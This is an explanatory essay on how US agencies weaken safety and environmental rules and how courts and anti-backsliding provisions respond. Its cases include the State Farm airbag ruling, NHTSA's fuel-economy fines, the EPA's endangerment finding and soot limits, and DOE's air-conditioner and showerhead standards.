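The leading case on relaxing a safety rule is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It expected airbags in about 60% of cars. By 1981 the carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and people could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that the rule might save few lives and repealed it.

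The Supreme Court struck down the repeal. All nine justices agreed that doubts about detachable belts did not justify giving up on airbags, and that NHTSA had failed to consider requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to its choice. A rule fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

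The carmakers argued that courts should review the repeal of a rule no more strictly than a decision never to make one. The Court disagreed, because Congress had told the agency to make safety rules and the existing rule was presumably the agency's best judgement of how to do so. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices who dissented in part, thought a new administration's different philosophy was a perfectly reasonable basis for reweighing costs and benefits, as long as the agency stayed within the law.

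In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court moved some way towards Rehnquist's view. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat a single swear word on television as a possible offence, after years of tolerating isolated ones. By five votes to four, the justices held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change, show that the new policy is lawful and rests on good reasons, and believe that the new policy is better, but doesn't have to prove that it is better. The agency must give a fuller explanation when the new policy depends on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

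Suppose an agency limited a pollutant to 10 units after finding that the necessary filter cost $100. If it now prefers a limit of 15 because it gives more weight to low car prices, it has to explain that preference, but it doesn't have to prove the earlier decision wrong. If its reason is instead that the filter costs $400, it must explain what was wrong with the earlier figure. And if manufacturers have already built factories to make the filter, it has to take their investment into account.

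Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought an agency should always have to explain why it changed its mind, since otherwise a change of political mood might be enough. Under either view, an agency can't pretend that nothing has changed, so the *Fox* test rules out the most obvious kind of quiet weakening. An agency can still weaken a standard openly if it has lawful and sensible reasons.

### A fine that inflation had shrunk

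NHTSA also sets fuel-economy standards, which each carmaker's fleet must meet on average. NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (2022) gives the formula for the fine, which is a dollar rate multiplied by the fleet's shortfall in tenths of a mile per gallon and by the number of vehicles. A carmaker can reduce its shortfall with credits earned by beating the standard in other years or bought from a rival.

Congress set the fine at $5 in 1975. Forty years later it was $5.50, a quarter of the roughly $22 needed to keep up with prices, although no one had decided to weaken it. A 1996 law required agencies to adjust their fines for inflation, but it capped the first increase at 10% and required them to round later ones to the nearest $10. Inflation never justified an increase of more than $5, so the later increases always rounded to zero.

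In 2015 Congress ordered every agency to raise its fines to catch up with inflation by the following summer, and limited the increase to 150% of the existing fine. NHTSA's fine was $5.50 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, so it could rise to $13.75, which NHTSA rounded to $14. At the old rate, a manufacturer whose fleet of a million cars missed the standard by 2 miles per gallon, or 20 tenths, would owe $5.50 × 20 × 1,000,000, or $110 million. The $15 rate in the table comes from a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

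| Rate per tenth of a mile per gallon | Model years | Fine for a million cars that miss by 2 miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | Up to 2018 | $110 million |
| $14 | 2019 to 2021 | $280 million |
| $15 | 2022, before Congress cancelled it | $300 million |
| $0 | 2022 onwards, since July 2025 | Nothing |

The penalty rate affects competition between carmakers. At the old rate of $5.50 per tenth of a mile per gallon, the fine for falling 2 miles per gallon short is $110 a car. If closing that gap costs $200 a car, a company that complies spends $90 a car more than a rival that pays the fine. At $14 per tenth, the fine is $280 a car, and complying is cheaper. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties*, some carmakers had chosen to pay because their less efficient models were so profitable.

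### Two defeats for the agency in court

Carmakers' trade groups estimated that the increase would cost the industry at least $1 billion a year. They also objected that companies had already designed their next models, and in December 2016 NHTSA agreed to apply the higher rate only from model year 2019. In January 2017, after Donald Trump took office, the agency began to delay that rule, first by 60 days, then by 90, then by 14. In July it postponed the rule indefinitely while it reconsidered the rate, inviting comments on the rate but not on the delay.

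Five states and three environmental groups sued. NHTSA objected that they had filed three or four days late, but the judges found that they had filed a day or two before the deadline. The judges also ruled that the plaintiffs had standing to sue, because states have an interest in protecting their territory and some of the groups' members lived beside busy roads and had breathing problems. Paris, Brussels and Madrid won their case over diesel cars on the merits but later lost it for lack of standing.

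In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2018), the Second Circuit struck down the delay on two grounds. Congress had set firm dates for the increase, and nothing in the law let the agency suspend it. NHTSA had also skipped notice and comment without good cause. The agency argued that the higher rate was about to take effect, but that was true only because its own third delay was running out.

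NHTSA then tried again with the proper procedure, taking comments on a proposal before issuing a final rule in July 2019 that restored the $5.50 fine. NHTSA (2019) argued that the inflation law didn't cover this fine and that, even if it did, an increase would harm the economy. In the Second Circuit's *State of New York v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2020), three judges, all of whom Trump had appointed to that court, rejected both arguments. In 1991, NHTSA itself had classed the fine as one that the law covered, and in 1997 it had raised the fine on that basis. The law allowed a smaller increase on economic grounds, but an agency had to request one by May 2016, and NHTSA was three years late.

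NHTSA lost the second case because Congress had fixed the formula and the date, which left the agency nothing to decide. The court therefore never judged the quality of NHTSA's economic analysis. A looser law, such as one requiring agencies to keep their fines "adequate," would have let NHTSA argue for $5.50 under the more forgiving test in *Fox*.

The electric carmaker Tesla supported the states in the 2020 case. Carmakers that miss the standard can buy credits from companies that beat it, so a higher fine makes an all-electric company's credits more valuable. Companies that profit from complying with a rule have a reason to defend it.

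### A third attempt, and then Congress

On 14 January 2021, six days before Trump left office, NHTSA delayed the $14 rate until model year 2022. The change took effect the same day, and NHTSA (2021) gave the public 11 days to comment afterwards. States and environmental groups sued again, but the Biden administration withdrew the rule in 2022, before any court ruled on it, and restored the $14 rate from model year 2019.

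At least one company paid the higher rate. In 2024 Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for missing the 2019 and 2020 standards, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). At $5.50, the same shortfall would have cost about $75 million.

On 4 July 2025 Congress set the maximum fine for missing fuel economy standards at zero. The law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* notes that the standards otherwise stay in place. The change was one short section of a large budget act, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. Congress weakened the standards openly, since the section was public and the figure in it was clear, although few people follow a budget debate for its effect on fuel economy.

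NHTSA calculates fines only after a model year ends, and it told carmakers they would owe nothing for any year since 2022. Companies that had spent money to comply gained no advantage over rivals that hadn't. Senate Republicans estimated that this would save the industry $200 million, according to CarSifu's *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties*, and the main trade group said many manufacturers had found the standards hard to meet. The courts had stopped NHTSA because it was disobeying Congress, so they had no grounds to object when Congress changed the law.

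### Greenhouse-gas standards for cars

The EPA regulates the exhaust of the same cars under the Clean Air Act, which requires it to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that it judges may endanger public health or welfare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. In 2009 the EPA formally concluded that they do endanger people. This decision, known as the endangerment finding, has been the legal basis for the federal standards ever since.

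| Date | What happened | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The EPA confirms its standards for 2022 to 2025 | The outgoing administration |
| April 2018 | The EPA finds the same standards too strict | The 2016 election |
| October 2019 | A court dismisses the states' challenge to that finding | A court, on procedural grounds |
| April 2020 | The EPA relaxes the standards for 2021 to 2026 | The 2016 election; no court ruled on the change |
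| December 2021 and April 2024 | The EPA tightens them, eventually as far as 2032 | The 2020 election |
| February 2026 | The EPA repeals the finding and the standards | The 2024 election, unless a court overturns the repeal |

In 2012 the EPA set emissions standards through model year 2025. Nobody could know what batteries or petrol would cost by then, so the agency also wrote a midterm evaluation into the rule. By April 2018 it had to publish a draft technical report, take comments on it, and decide whether the standards for the last four years were still appropriate. If they weren't, it had to start the process of changing them. Like the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, the rule set the questions for the review before the evidence was available.

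The Obama administration finished the evaluation more than a year early. On 12 January 2017, eight days before it left office, it concluded that carmakers could meet the standards at a reasonable cost. Carmakers complained that the EPA had rushed. Even if the conclusion was right, the timing made it look like an attempt to bind the next administration. The new administration reopened the evaluation anyway and announced the opposite conclusion in April 2018, citing cheap petrol, weak demand for electric cars and the cost to buyers. Petrol was cheaper than the EPA had forecast in 2012, but the agency already knew that in January 2017.

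California and other states challenged the reversal. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, dismissed their case in October 2019 because the new conclusion had not yet changed any standard, so the states would have to wait for the rule itself. The evaluation thus made the EPA study the question and publish its reasoning, but nobody could enforce the result.

The April 2020 rule slowed the annual tightening of the standards from about 5% to 1.5%. After five years at those rates, the looser standards would allow about 20% more carbon dioxide per mile (0.985⁵ ÷ 0.95⁵ ≈ 1.2). The case against the rule looked strong. The government's estimates of its net benefits ranged from negative to positive, and the EPA's Science Advisory Board, many of whose members the administration had appointed, had found significant weaknesses in the analysis behind the proposal. The change also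 depended on new findings about cost and safety that contradicted earlier ones, so *Fox* required a detailed explanation.

No court ever decided whether the explanation was good enough. After Joe Biden took office, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to put the case on hold, and then replaced the standards from model year 2023. The relaxation therefore governed two of the six model years it was meant to cover. (California, which sets its own vehicle standards, fought a separate battle.)

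Elections, rather than courts, decided most of the changes to the American car standards, even though states were ready to sue at every stage. This is because a major rule takes a year or two to write, and a challenge to it often takes as long again. An administration that starts promptly may still be out of office before the judges rule, and its successor can then ask the court to pause the case.

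### The endangerment finding

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and, with it, all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned in September in *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) that the agency was now doing the same for power plants.

The EPA bases the repeal mainly on its reading of the law. It now holds that this part of the Clean Air Act covers pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and does not authorize regulation to protect the global climate. It also argues that regulating American vehicles would be futile because the effect on the climate would be too small to matter. Relying on law more than science reduces the burden the EPA would face under *Fox* if it contradicted its own earlier findings about global warming. But the legal argument must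 overcome *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

This case matters much more than the earlier ones because, if the judges uphold the EPA's reading, no later administration could restore the standards without a new law from Congress. If they reject it, the finding and the standards come back.

The futility argument has also led to a dispute over notice and comment. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a motion filed on 29 July by about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups. The challengers say that the EPA's proposal relied on a draft report by a small group of researchers sceptical of mainstream climate science, and that a federal judge later found that this group had broken transparency laws. In the final rule, the EPA replaced the report with a new analysis whose methods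 and data, according to the motion, nobody outside the agency had seen. If that is right, the EPA adopted a different argument from the one the public had commented on. The challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the agency could redo this part. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and health groups had already filed a separate lawsuit over the procedure in June.

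Menton, who supports the repeal, considers this complaint trivial and suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president might take office in 2029. His *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) traces the slow progress of the case. The first challenge reached the D.C. Circuit on 18 February. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but declined to schedule the main written arguments. One of the motions that followed asked it to suspend the repeal. There was still no schedule for those arguments in mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, another site hostile to climate regulation. The repeal stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, but the experience of 2021 shows why challengers might still choose to stall.

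### How often the agencies lost

The fuel-economy rulings were among many court losses for federal agencies during Trump's first term. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University's law school, tracked roughly 250 legal challenges to agency actions from that term, many of them deregulatory. The agencies won about 22% of the challenges. Bethany Davis Noll, who worked on the count, estimated that agencies under earlier presidents usually won about 70% of the time.

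The other agencies lost for much the same reasons as NHTSA. Early on, many of them suspended rules without notice and comment. Later they more often followed that procedure but misread the law, or failed to explain why they had abandoned earlier findings. A more careful agency could have avoided many of these defeats, so the low success rate doesn't show that courts will stop most relaxations.

The count has other weaknesses:

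- Challengers choose which cases to bring and often where to bring them, so the weakest rules and the friendliest courts are over-represented. Nobody sues over a relaxation that is plainly lawful.
- The institute counted a case as a loss for the agency if it withdrew its action after someone sued, even though no judge had ruled.
- A case about a two-month delay counts as much as one about a national standard, and the most important relaxation of the car standards never produced a ruling at all.
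- The 70% figure comes from older studies of different kinds of cases, so the gap between the two rates is only a rough guide.

The institute was also not neutral, because it filed briefs against NHTSA in both fuel-economy cases, with Davis Noll among its lawyers. That involvement matters less for a count of public rulings than for a matter of opinion, but the count still required judgment about which cases to include and what counted as a win.

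An agency's loss in court is also not always final. NHTSA lost in 2018 and tried again with a better procedure, and an agency that loses only because of poor reasoning can return with better reasons. In such cases the court delays the weakening and forces the agency to explain it. The delay matters most if an election comes before the second attempt is finished.

Similar disputes have returned in Trump's second term. In October 2026, D.C. Circuit judges seemed doubtful about how the EPA had extended the deadlines for oil and gas companies to cut methane pollution, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

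### A science panel without an agency

For some air pollutants, Congress also requires outside review. The EPA sets national limits on each of these pollutants in outdoor air and must review the limits every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, seven outside experts appointed by the head of the EPA, recommends any changes. The EPA can reject the advice, but it must publish its reasons if its rule differs from the committee's recommendations in any important respect. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes this procedure in detail. The FDA has no general duty to publish its reasons when it overrules its own advisers.

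The committee's seven members can't cover every relevant field, so for decades the EPA also appointed a larger specialist panel for each pollutant. In October 2018 it disbanded the panel on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that damage the heart and lungs. It could do this because the law requires only the committee. The following spring the committee told the EPA that its members lacked the necessary expertise and asked the agency to restore the panel or appoint a similar one. The EPA offered a pool of consultants instead.

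A year after their dismissal, 20 of the panel's former members met independently near Washington. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted the meeting, and Christopher Frey, a former chair of the official committee, led it. They followed the EPA's usual methods, with a public session, written comments and a formal report. They advised cutting the annual limit on fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to between 8 and 10, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. The EPA had originally chosen these scientists for the same task, which is a reason not to doubt their advice because of the host's politics.

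The official committee couldn't agree on the annual limit. Some members thought the evidence linking particles to deaths was still too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air already met the standard. In December 2020 the EPA sided with the first group and kept the limit at 12. Because the EPA had disbanded the panel, the report its members wrote unofficially counted only as a public comment, and the agency didn't have to explain in writing why it disagreed.

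Courts stopped a related attempt to change who advises the EPA. In 2017 the agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, but not people who worked for the industries it regulates. In April 2020 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the policy because the agency had failed to explain why it was departing from existing ethics rules, which allowed committee members to hold such grants.

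The D.C. Circuit paused the challenge to the December 2020 decision at the new administration's request, then agreed to eight more pauses. More than five years later, the case was still on hold without a ruling. Meanwhile, the Biden administration dismissed the committee's members, appointed new ones and restored a specialist panel. The new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, the same range as the unofficial panel, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. This confirmation was not fully independent, because the new chair, Lianne Sheppard, had been a member of the unofficial panel, and Frey had joined the EPA. In 2024 the agency chose 9 but left the daily limit at 35.

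Industry groups and Republican-led states sued, and the D.C. Circuit heard their arguments in December 2024. After Trump returned to office, the EPA said it would write a new rule, but in November 2025 it asked the judges to strike down the limit instead. In the motion, quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams, the agency "confesses error" and asks for a ruling before 7 February 2026, the deadline for identifying areas that fail the standard. If the judges had agreed, the limit would have returned to 12 without a proposal, public comments, advice from the committee or any explanation of why 12 was safe.

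On 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously refused the administration's motion to remove the EPA's 2024 fine particulate standard. They held that the EPA could revise the standard early, without the full review it must carry out every five years, and rejected the argument that it should have considered costs. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* describes the motion as part of a pattern in which the administration asks courts to remove rules it no longer wants to defend. This avoids notice and comment, and it can be hard to block when the government and the challengers both want the rule gone. In this case, other states and health groups had joined to defend the limit.

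The ruling left the stricter standard in place "for now" (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*), but it may also help the EPA loosen the limit later. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) points out that if the agency could tighten the standard without a full review, it can now also reconsider it without one. The EPA would still have to propose the change, answer comments and explain any important difference from its committee's advice. However, it dismissed that committee's members in January 2025 and can choose their successors.

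The Biden-era limit also needs the EPA's cooperation to have much effect, because a national air standard doesn't directly restrict any factory. The EPA first has to identify the areas where the air is too dirty, and the states then write plans to clean them up. The EPA missed the February deadline for identifying these areas, and Lawrence (2026), in *EPA’s tougher soot standard upheld in court*, reports that litigation over how to carry out the standard continues. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

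## Do rules that forbid backward steps hold?

The EPA can lawfully loosen the soot limit that the judges upheld in June if it follows the right procedure and explains its reasons well. A non-regression rule would forbid this however good the reasons were, and a judge would only have to compare the old standard with the new one, without assessing the economics. American lawyers call such rules anti-backsliding provisions. Congress has written several, and they protect different things.

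| Law | What an agency may not weaken | When it may still loosen something |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Policy and Conservation Act, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1) | Efficiency standards for appliances | The provision lists no exceptions |
| Clean Water Act, section 402(o) | Pollution limits in an existing discharge permit | In listed circumstances, down to a fixed minimum |
| Clean Air Act, section 172(e) | Pollution controls in areas that haven't met a national air standard | The EPA may relax the standard itself |

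The appliance provision is the shortest. The Secretary of Energy may not adopt an amended standard that "increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a product or "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency". The same rule covers water use by showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals.

Discharge permits set limits for a particular factory or sewage works. A new permit may not contain limits "less stringent than the comparable effluent limitations in the previous permit" unless an exception applies, and guidance from the EPA accordingly describes the prohibition as conditional. One exception depends on the river or lake. If the water is still too dirty, the revised limits must together bring it up to standard, and if it is clean enough, the change must fit the state's policy against letting it deteriorate. The other exceptions concern the plant or the permit:

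- The owner has substantially altered the plant.
- New information would have justified a looser limit at the start. New regulations, guidance and test methods don't count.
- The authority made a technical or legal mistake when it set a limit case by case.
- Something outside the owner's control has made a looser limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy.
- The owner has obtained one of the variances that the act provides.
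- The owner installed the required treatment equipment and ran it properly, but still can't meet the limit.

Even then, the new limit can't be looser than the current national minimum for that industry or cause the water to fail its quality standard. Excluding new test methods is useful because an agency could otherwise change its test and treat the result as new information.

Under the air provision, if the EPA relaxes a national limit, areas that haven't met the old limit must still have pollution controls "not less stringent" than before, as the D.C. Circuit explains in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*.

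### An air conditioner rated 13

The appliance rule grew out of frustration with the Department of Energy (DOE). The department missed several deadlines and then decided in 1983 that nine types of appliance needed no standards. In 1987 Congress wrote the first standards into the law itself, ordered DOE to review them by fixed dates, and barred it from weakening them.

Congress set a minimum seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER) of 10 for most central air conditioners. SEER is the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. In October 2000, DOE proposed raising the minimum to 12. After taking comments, it published a final standard of 13 on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply. A unit rated 13 uses 23% less electricity than one rated 10 for the same cooling, and a unit rated 12 uses 17%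 less.

The new administration postponed the rule on 2 February and suspended it indefinitely on 20 April, both times without taking comments. The manufacturers' trade group asked for a standard of 12, and in May 2002 DOE withdrew the standard of 13 and adopted 12. DOE also decided that a new standard would raise the floor only after an effective date DOE had chosen or after DOE had finished reconsidering the standard, whichever came later.

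Ten states and several consumer and environmental groups challenged the change and won in the Second Circuit (*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, 2004). Both sides accepted that the floor existed, so the court had to decide when it had risen from 10 to 13. The judges held that it rose on publication, because Congress had set DOE's deadlines by publication date and treated publication as the last step in making a standard.

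The judges also explained why the floor had to rise before manufacturers had to comply. Under the 1987 timetable, DOE was to publish a heat-pump standard by 1994, review it by 2001 and enforce it from 2002. If the floor rose only on the compliance date, DOE could have cancelled a seven-year-old standard before anyone had to meet it. DOE's own definition was worse, because the department could have kept the floor from ever rising by repeatedly reconsidering each new standard. The judges noted that DOE had adopted this definition after the challengers sued.

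DOE and the manufacturers threatened to appeal but decided against it, according to BuildingGreen's *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (2004), and the minimum of 13 took effect in January 2006. The Energy Information Administration's *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps* calls this a 30% increase in required efficiency. The rule against backward steps blocked the weaker standard entirely, and no judge had to decide whether 12 was the better policy.

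But the floor rises only when a standard is published, so DOE could still avoid raising it by not publishing. At the end of 2016, it signed four finished standards and posted them for 45 days so that people could report errors. The new administration didn't send them to the Federal Register until a court ordered it to, and they were published in January 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). DOE delayed the standards by about three years but didn't weaken them.

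### Which ozone controls had to survive?

The EPA tightened its national limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, in 1997 and again in 2008. Section 172(e) didn't literally apply, because neither change relaxed the limit. The EPA still accepted that areas with dirty air should not lose protection in the change, but it then dropped several controls.

| Decision | Old and new limits | Controls that had to survive |
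|---|---|---|
| *South Coast* (2006) | 120 parts per billion over one hour, replaced by about 84 over eight hours | Permit rules for new factories; fees on large polluters in the worst areas that miss their deadlines; backup plans for areas that fall behind; emission limits for transport plans |
| *South Coast* (2018) | About 84, replaced by 75, both over eight hours | Deadlines for meeting the old limit; permit rules and transport checks in "orphan areas" |

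An area could lose protection under a stricter limit if its smog category changed. In a "severe" area, a new factory that emits 100 tonnes of an ozone-forming pollutant a year normally has to secure cuts of 130 tonnes elsewhere. In a "moderate" area, it has to secure only 115, and a factory that emits 50 tonnes has to secure none. Some areas were severe under the one-hour limit but moderate under the stricter one that replaced it, so without the 2006 decision they could have allowed more pollution. In explaining its ruling, the D.C. Circuit said Congress intended air quality to be "improved until safe and never allowed to retreat thereafter".

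Three years later, the same court found that another part of the EPA's rules for the eight-hour limit violated the provision (D.C. Circuit, 2009). In 2015 the EPA withdrew the limit of 84, reasoning that no area could meet 75 without first meeting 84, according to ELR's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2018). The judges in that case agreed that the EPA could withdraw an old limit if it kept adequate protections, but found that it hadn't.

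In *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2018), the D.C. Circuit struck down two changes affecting orphan areas, which the EPA still listed as failing the old limit but had never listed as failing the new one. The agency had released these areas from some controls and had let states demote other controls to contingency measures, which take effect only if something goes wrong. E&E News' *In win for greens, court nixes parts of Obama-era ozone rule* reports that the EPA had also unlawfully excused areas from their deadlines for meeting the old limit.

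The EPA therefore lost three times in twelve years, under presidents of both parties. Courts enforced the provision each time someone sued, but that didn't stop the agency from trying again. The provision may also protect less if the EPA now loosens its soot limit. Few areas have controls under the limit of 9 that the provision would preserve, because the agency hasn't identified which areas fail that limit.

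### A shower with three nozzles

In 1992 Congress limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. It defined a showerhead only as "any showerhead", including handheld ones but not safety showers. Manufacturers began to sell fixtures with several nozzles. In 2011 the Department of Energy announced that nozzles sold as one unit counted together toward the limit, and in 2013 it put this into a regulation.

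In the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2020), a rule from the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, it switched to counting each nozzle separately. The limit stayed at 2.5 gallons, but a fixture with three nozzles could now use

$$3 \times 2.5 = 7.5 \text{ gallons a minute.}$$

An eight-minute shower could use 60 gallons instead of 20. DOE argued that the floor didn't apply because it had changed a definition, not a standard. It also pointed out that the new definition matched the one used by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and that it didn't limit body sprays, which can use just as much water.

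The Biden administration restored the 2013 definition a year later because it fitted the law's purposes better. The Department of Energy (DOE, 2022) released a marked-up copy showing which edits the White House's regulatory office had recommended, so readers can follow the late changes to the wording. The next reversal came with much less explanation. On 9 April 2025, President Trump ordered DOE to repeal the definition without taking comments. Two days later, DOE signed a repeal, published in the Federal Register (2025), and gave as its reason that the president had ordered it and DOE had no choice.

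It isn't clear that three-nozzle fixtures are now legal. The repeal leaves only the wording from 1992. DOE considered that wording clear in 2011 and counted the nozzles together, but in 2020 it considered the wording ambiguous and counted them separately. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *AWE Opposes “Shower Act” Aimed at Weakening Efficiency Standard* (2026) argues that current law still forbids these fixtures and that only Congress could change this. In 2024, the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency standards, counted 14 states with stricter limits of their own, and a federal definition doesn't determine how those states count nozzles.

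Whether the 2020 rule weakened the standard depends on the baseline. Compared with the 2013 regulation, it tripled the permitted flow of a three-nozzle fixture. But a manufacturer could argue that the 2011 guidance had tightened the limit by redefining a word, and that DOE was only undoing that change. A rule against backward steps that covered definitions and test methods as well as numbers would have avoided much of this argument, but it would also have made a wrong definition harder to correct.

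### A new class with no standard

DOE can also divide a product into classes, which is often sensible. A glass oven door wastes some heat, for example, but people value it, and the law lets DOE protect such features. In 2018 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, asked for a separate class of dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour. DOE created this class in 2020 and then added similar ones for fast washing machines and dryers.

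It set no standards for the new classes. A maker could therefore exempt a dishwasher from the energy and water limits by shortening its cycle, even though the published limits for ordinary dishwashers hadn't changed.

The Biden administration abolished the classes in 2022, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2024 that the administration hadn't justified this. The duty to give reasons thus protected the looser rule. The judges also doubted that the Department of Energy (DOE) could limit the water used by dishwashers and washing machines, because Congress had mentioned water only for showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) suggests that the judges' doubt could help DOE defend the removal of other water limits.

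### The rollbacks of 2025

On 12 May 2025 DOE announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. Of these actions, 24 concerned efficiency standards, including 21 proposed rules. In the proposals, DOE argues for a new reading of the floor, under which the law protects only the standards Congress originally wrote and DOE can cancel any stricter ones it has added since. DOE also argues that the floor doesn't cover products that DOE itself brought into the programme.

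Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), an article on an environmental law blog, makes four objections based on the text:

- The floor applies to every covered product, and Congress never set numbers for the products that DOE added.
- The next part of the law uses "maximum" for DOE's own standards and requires them to improve efficiency.
- Congress could easily have written that only its own numbers counted, but it didn't.
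- People can petition for an amended standard only if it would save significant energy, so the law treats "amended" as meaning stricter.

The air-conditioner case also counts against DOE's new reading. Congress set the number at 10, so under that reading DOE could have replaced 13 with 12. A 1987 Senate report, quoted in the same judgment, gives DOE some support because it says that new standards may not be lower than "those established by the legislation". But a committee's summary is weak evidence against the wording of the law, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

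No court appears to have ruled on this argument as of early December 2026, because DOE has finalised so little. The other changes in the table came from Congress and the courts.

| Product | What happened | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Showerheads | DOE repealed the definition | In force since May 2025 |
| Miscellaneous gas products, such as patio heaters | DOE removed them from the programme before setting any standard | Final, May 2025 |
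| The 21 proposals | DOE asked for comments | Not among the final rules the Congressional Research Service listed in August 2026 |
| Some gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators | Congress cancelled three new standards | Law since 2025 |
| Furnaces and water heaters | The Supreme Court set aside a ruling that had upheld the standards | Back in the D.C. Circuit since June 2026 |
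| Ovens, stoves and cooktops | A court ordered DOE to reconsider its 2024 standard | Back at DOE since August 2026 |

Neither of the two final rules from the 2025 package lowered a published efficiency number. A later rule, the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), concerns power supplies that a 2014 law already exempts. The ban on backward steps may explain why the department has gone no further, but the department could equally be short of staff or busy with other rules. Beveridge & Diamond's *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge* predicted lawsuits, which would also give the department a reason to be careful.

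The floor couldn't stop Congress, which cancelled the three standards under the Congressional Review Act. That law bars an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule without new legislation, so a later administration would find it harder to restore the standards.

The rule against backward steps also protects a standard only if the standard was lawful when adopted. Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules* reports that the Supreme Court reopened review of the furnace and water-heater rules because the administration intended to revise them. Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*, describes the order as a second chance for the gas industry's challenge. The Fifth Circuit struck down the stove rule (Farah, 2026, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*) because DOE had not followed the proper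 procedure, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Douses Biden-Era Gas Stove Efficiency Regs*. As with the soot limit, an administration that dislikes a standard can hope to lose when the standard is challenged in court.

In July 2026 DOE also tried to prevent future increases in its standards. DOE's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposal to require that any new standard cut a product's energy use by 10% or save two quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years. The Congressional Research Service tested a different threshold, 0.3 quadrillion, on the 26 standards DOE completed from 2013 to 2017. That threshold would have eliminated 14 of them, though these accounted for only 8% of the energy saved. The non-regression rule doesn't forbid such thresholds, because leaving a standard unchanged doesn't weaken it.

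Manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process but didn't want the changes to apply to finished standards (Walton, 2026, *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*). Some have already paid for new production lines. They have warned that rollbacks would strand this investment and help foreign competitors (Appliance Standards Awareness Project, *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes*). Tesla had a similar commercial reason to support higher fuel-economy fines.

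### Does a floor freeze mistakes?

The main objection to such rules is that they make regulators' mistakes permanent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Amicus Brief in NRDC vs Spencer Abraham* argued that DOE had rushed out the air-conditioner standard in the last days of an administration, and that the rule against lowering standards would prevent anyone from reconsidering it. The judges answered that companies could still challenge the standard itself in court. That helps only if the standard was unlawful, not if it later turned out to be too expensive.

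DOE's forecasts can be wrong. In 2016 it estimated that the strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years, and in 2021 it cut that estimate by a third, to 0.25. An error like this could mean that a standard judged worthwhile is too costly, though a smaller saving doesn't prove that by itself.

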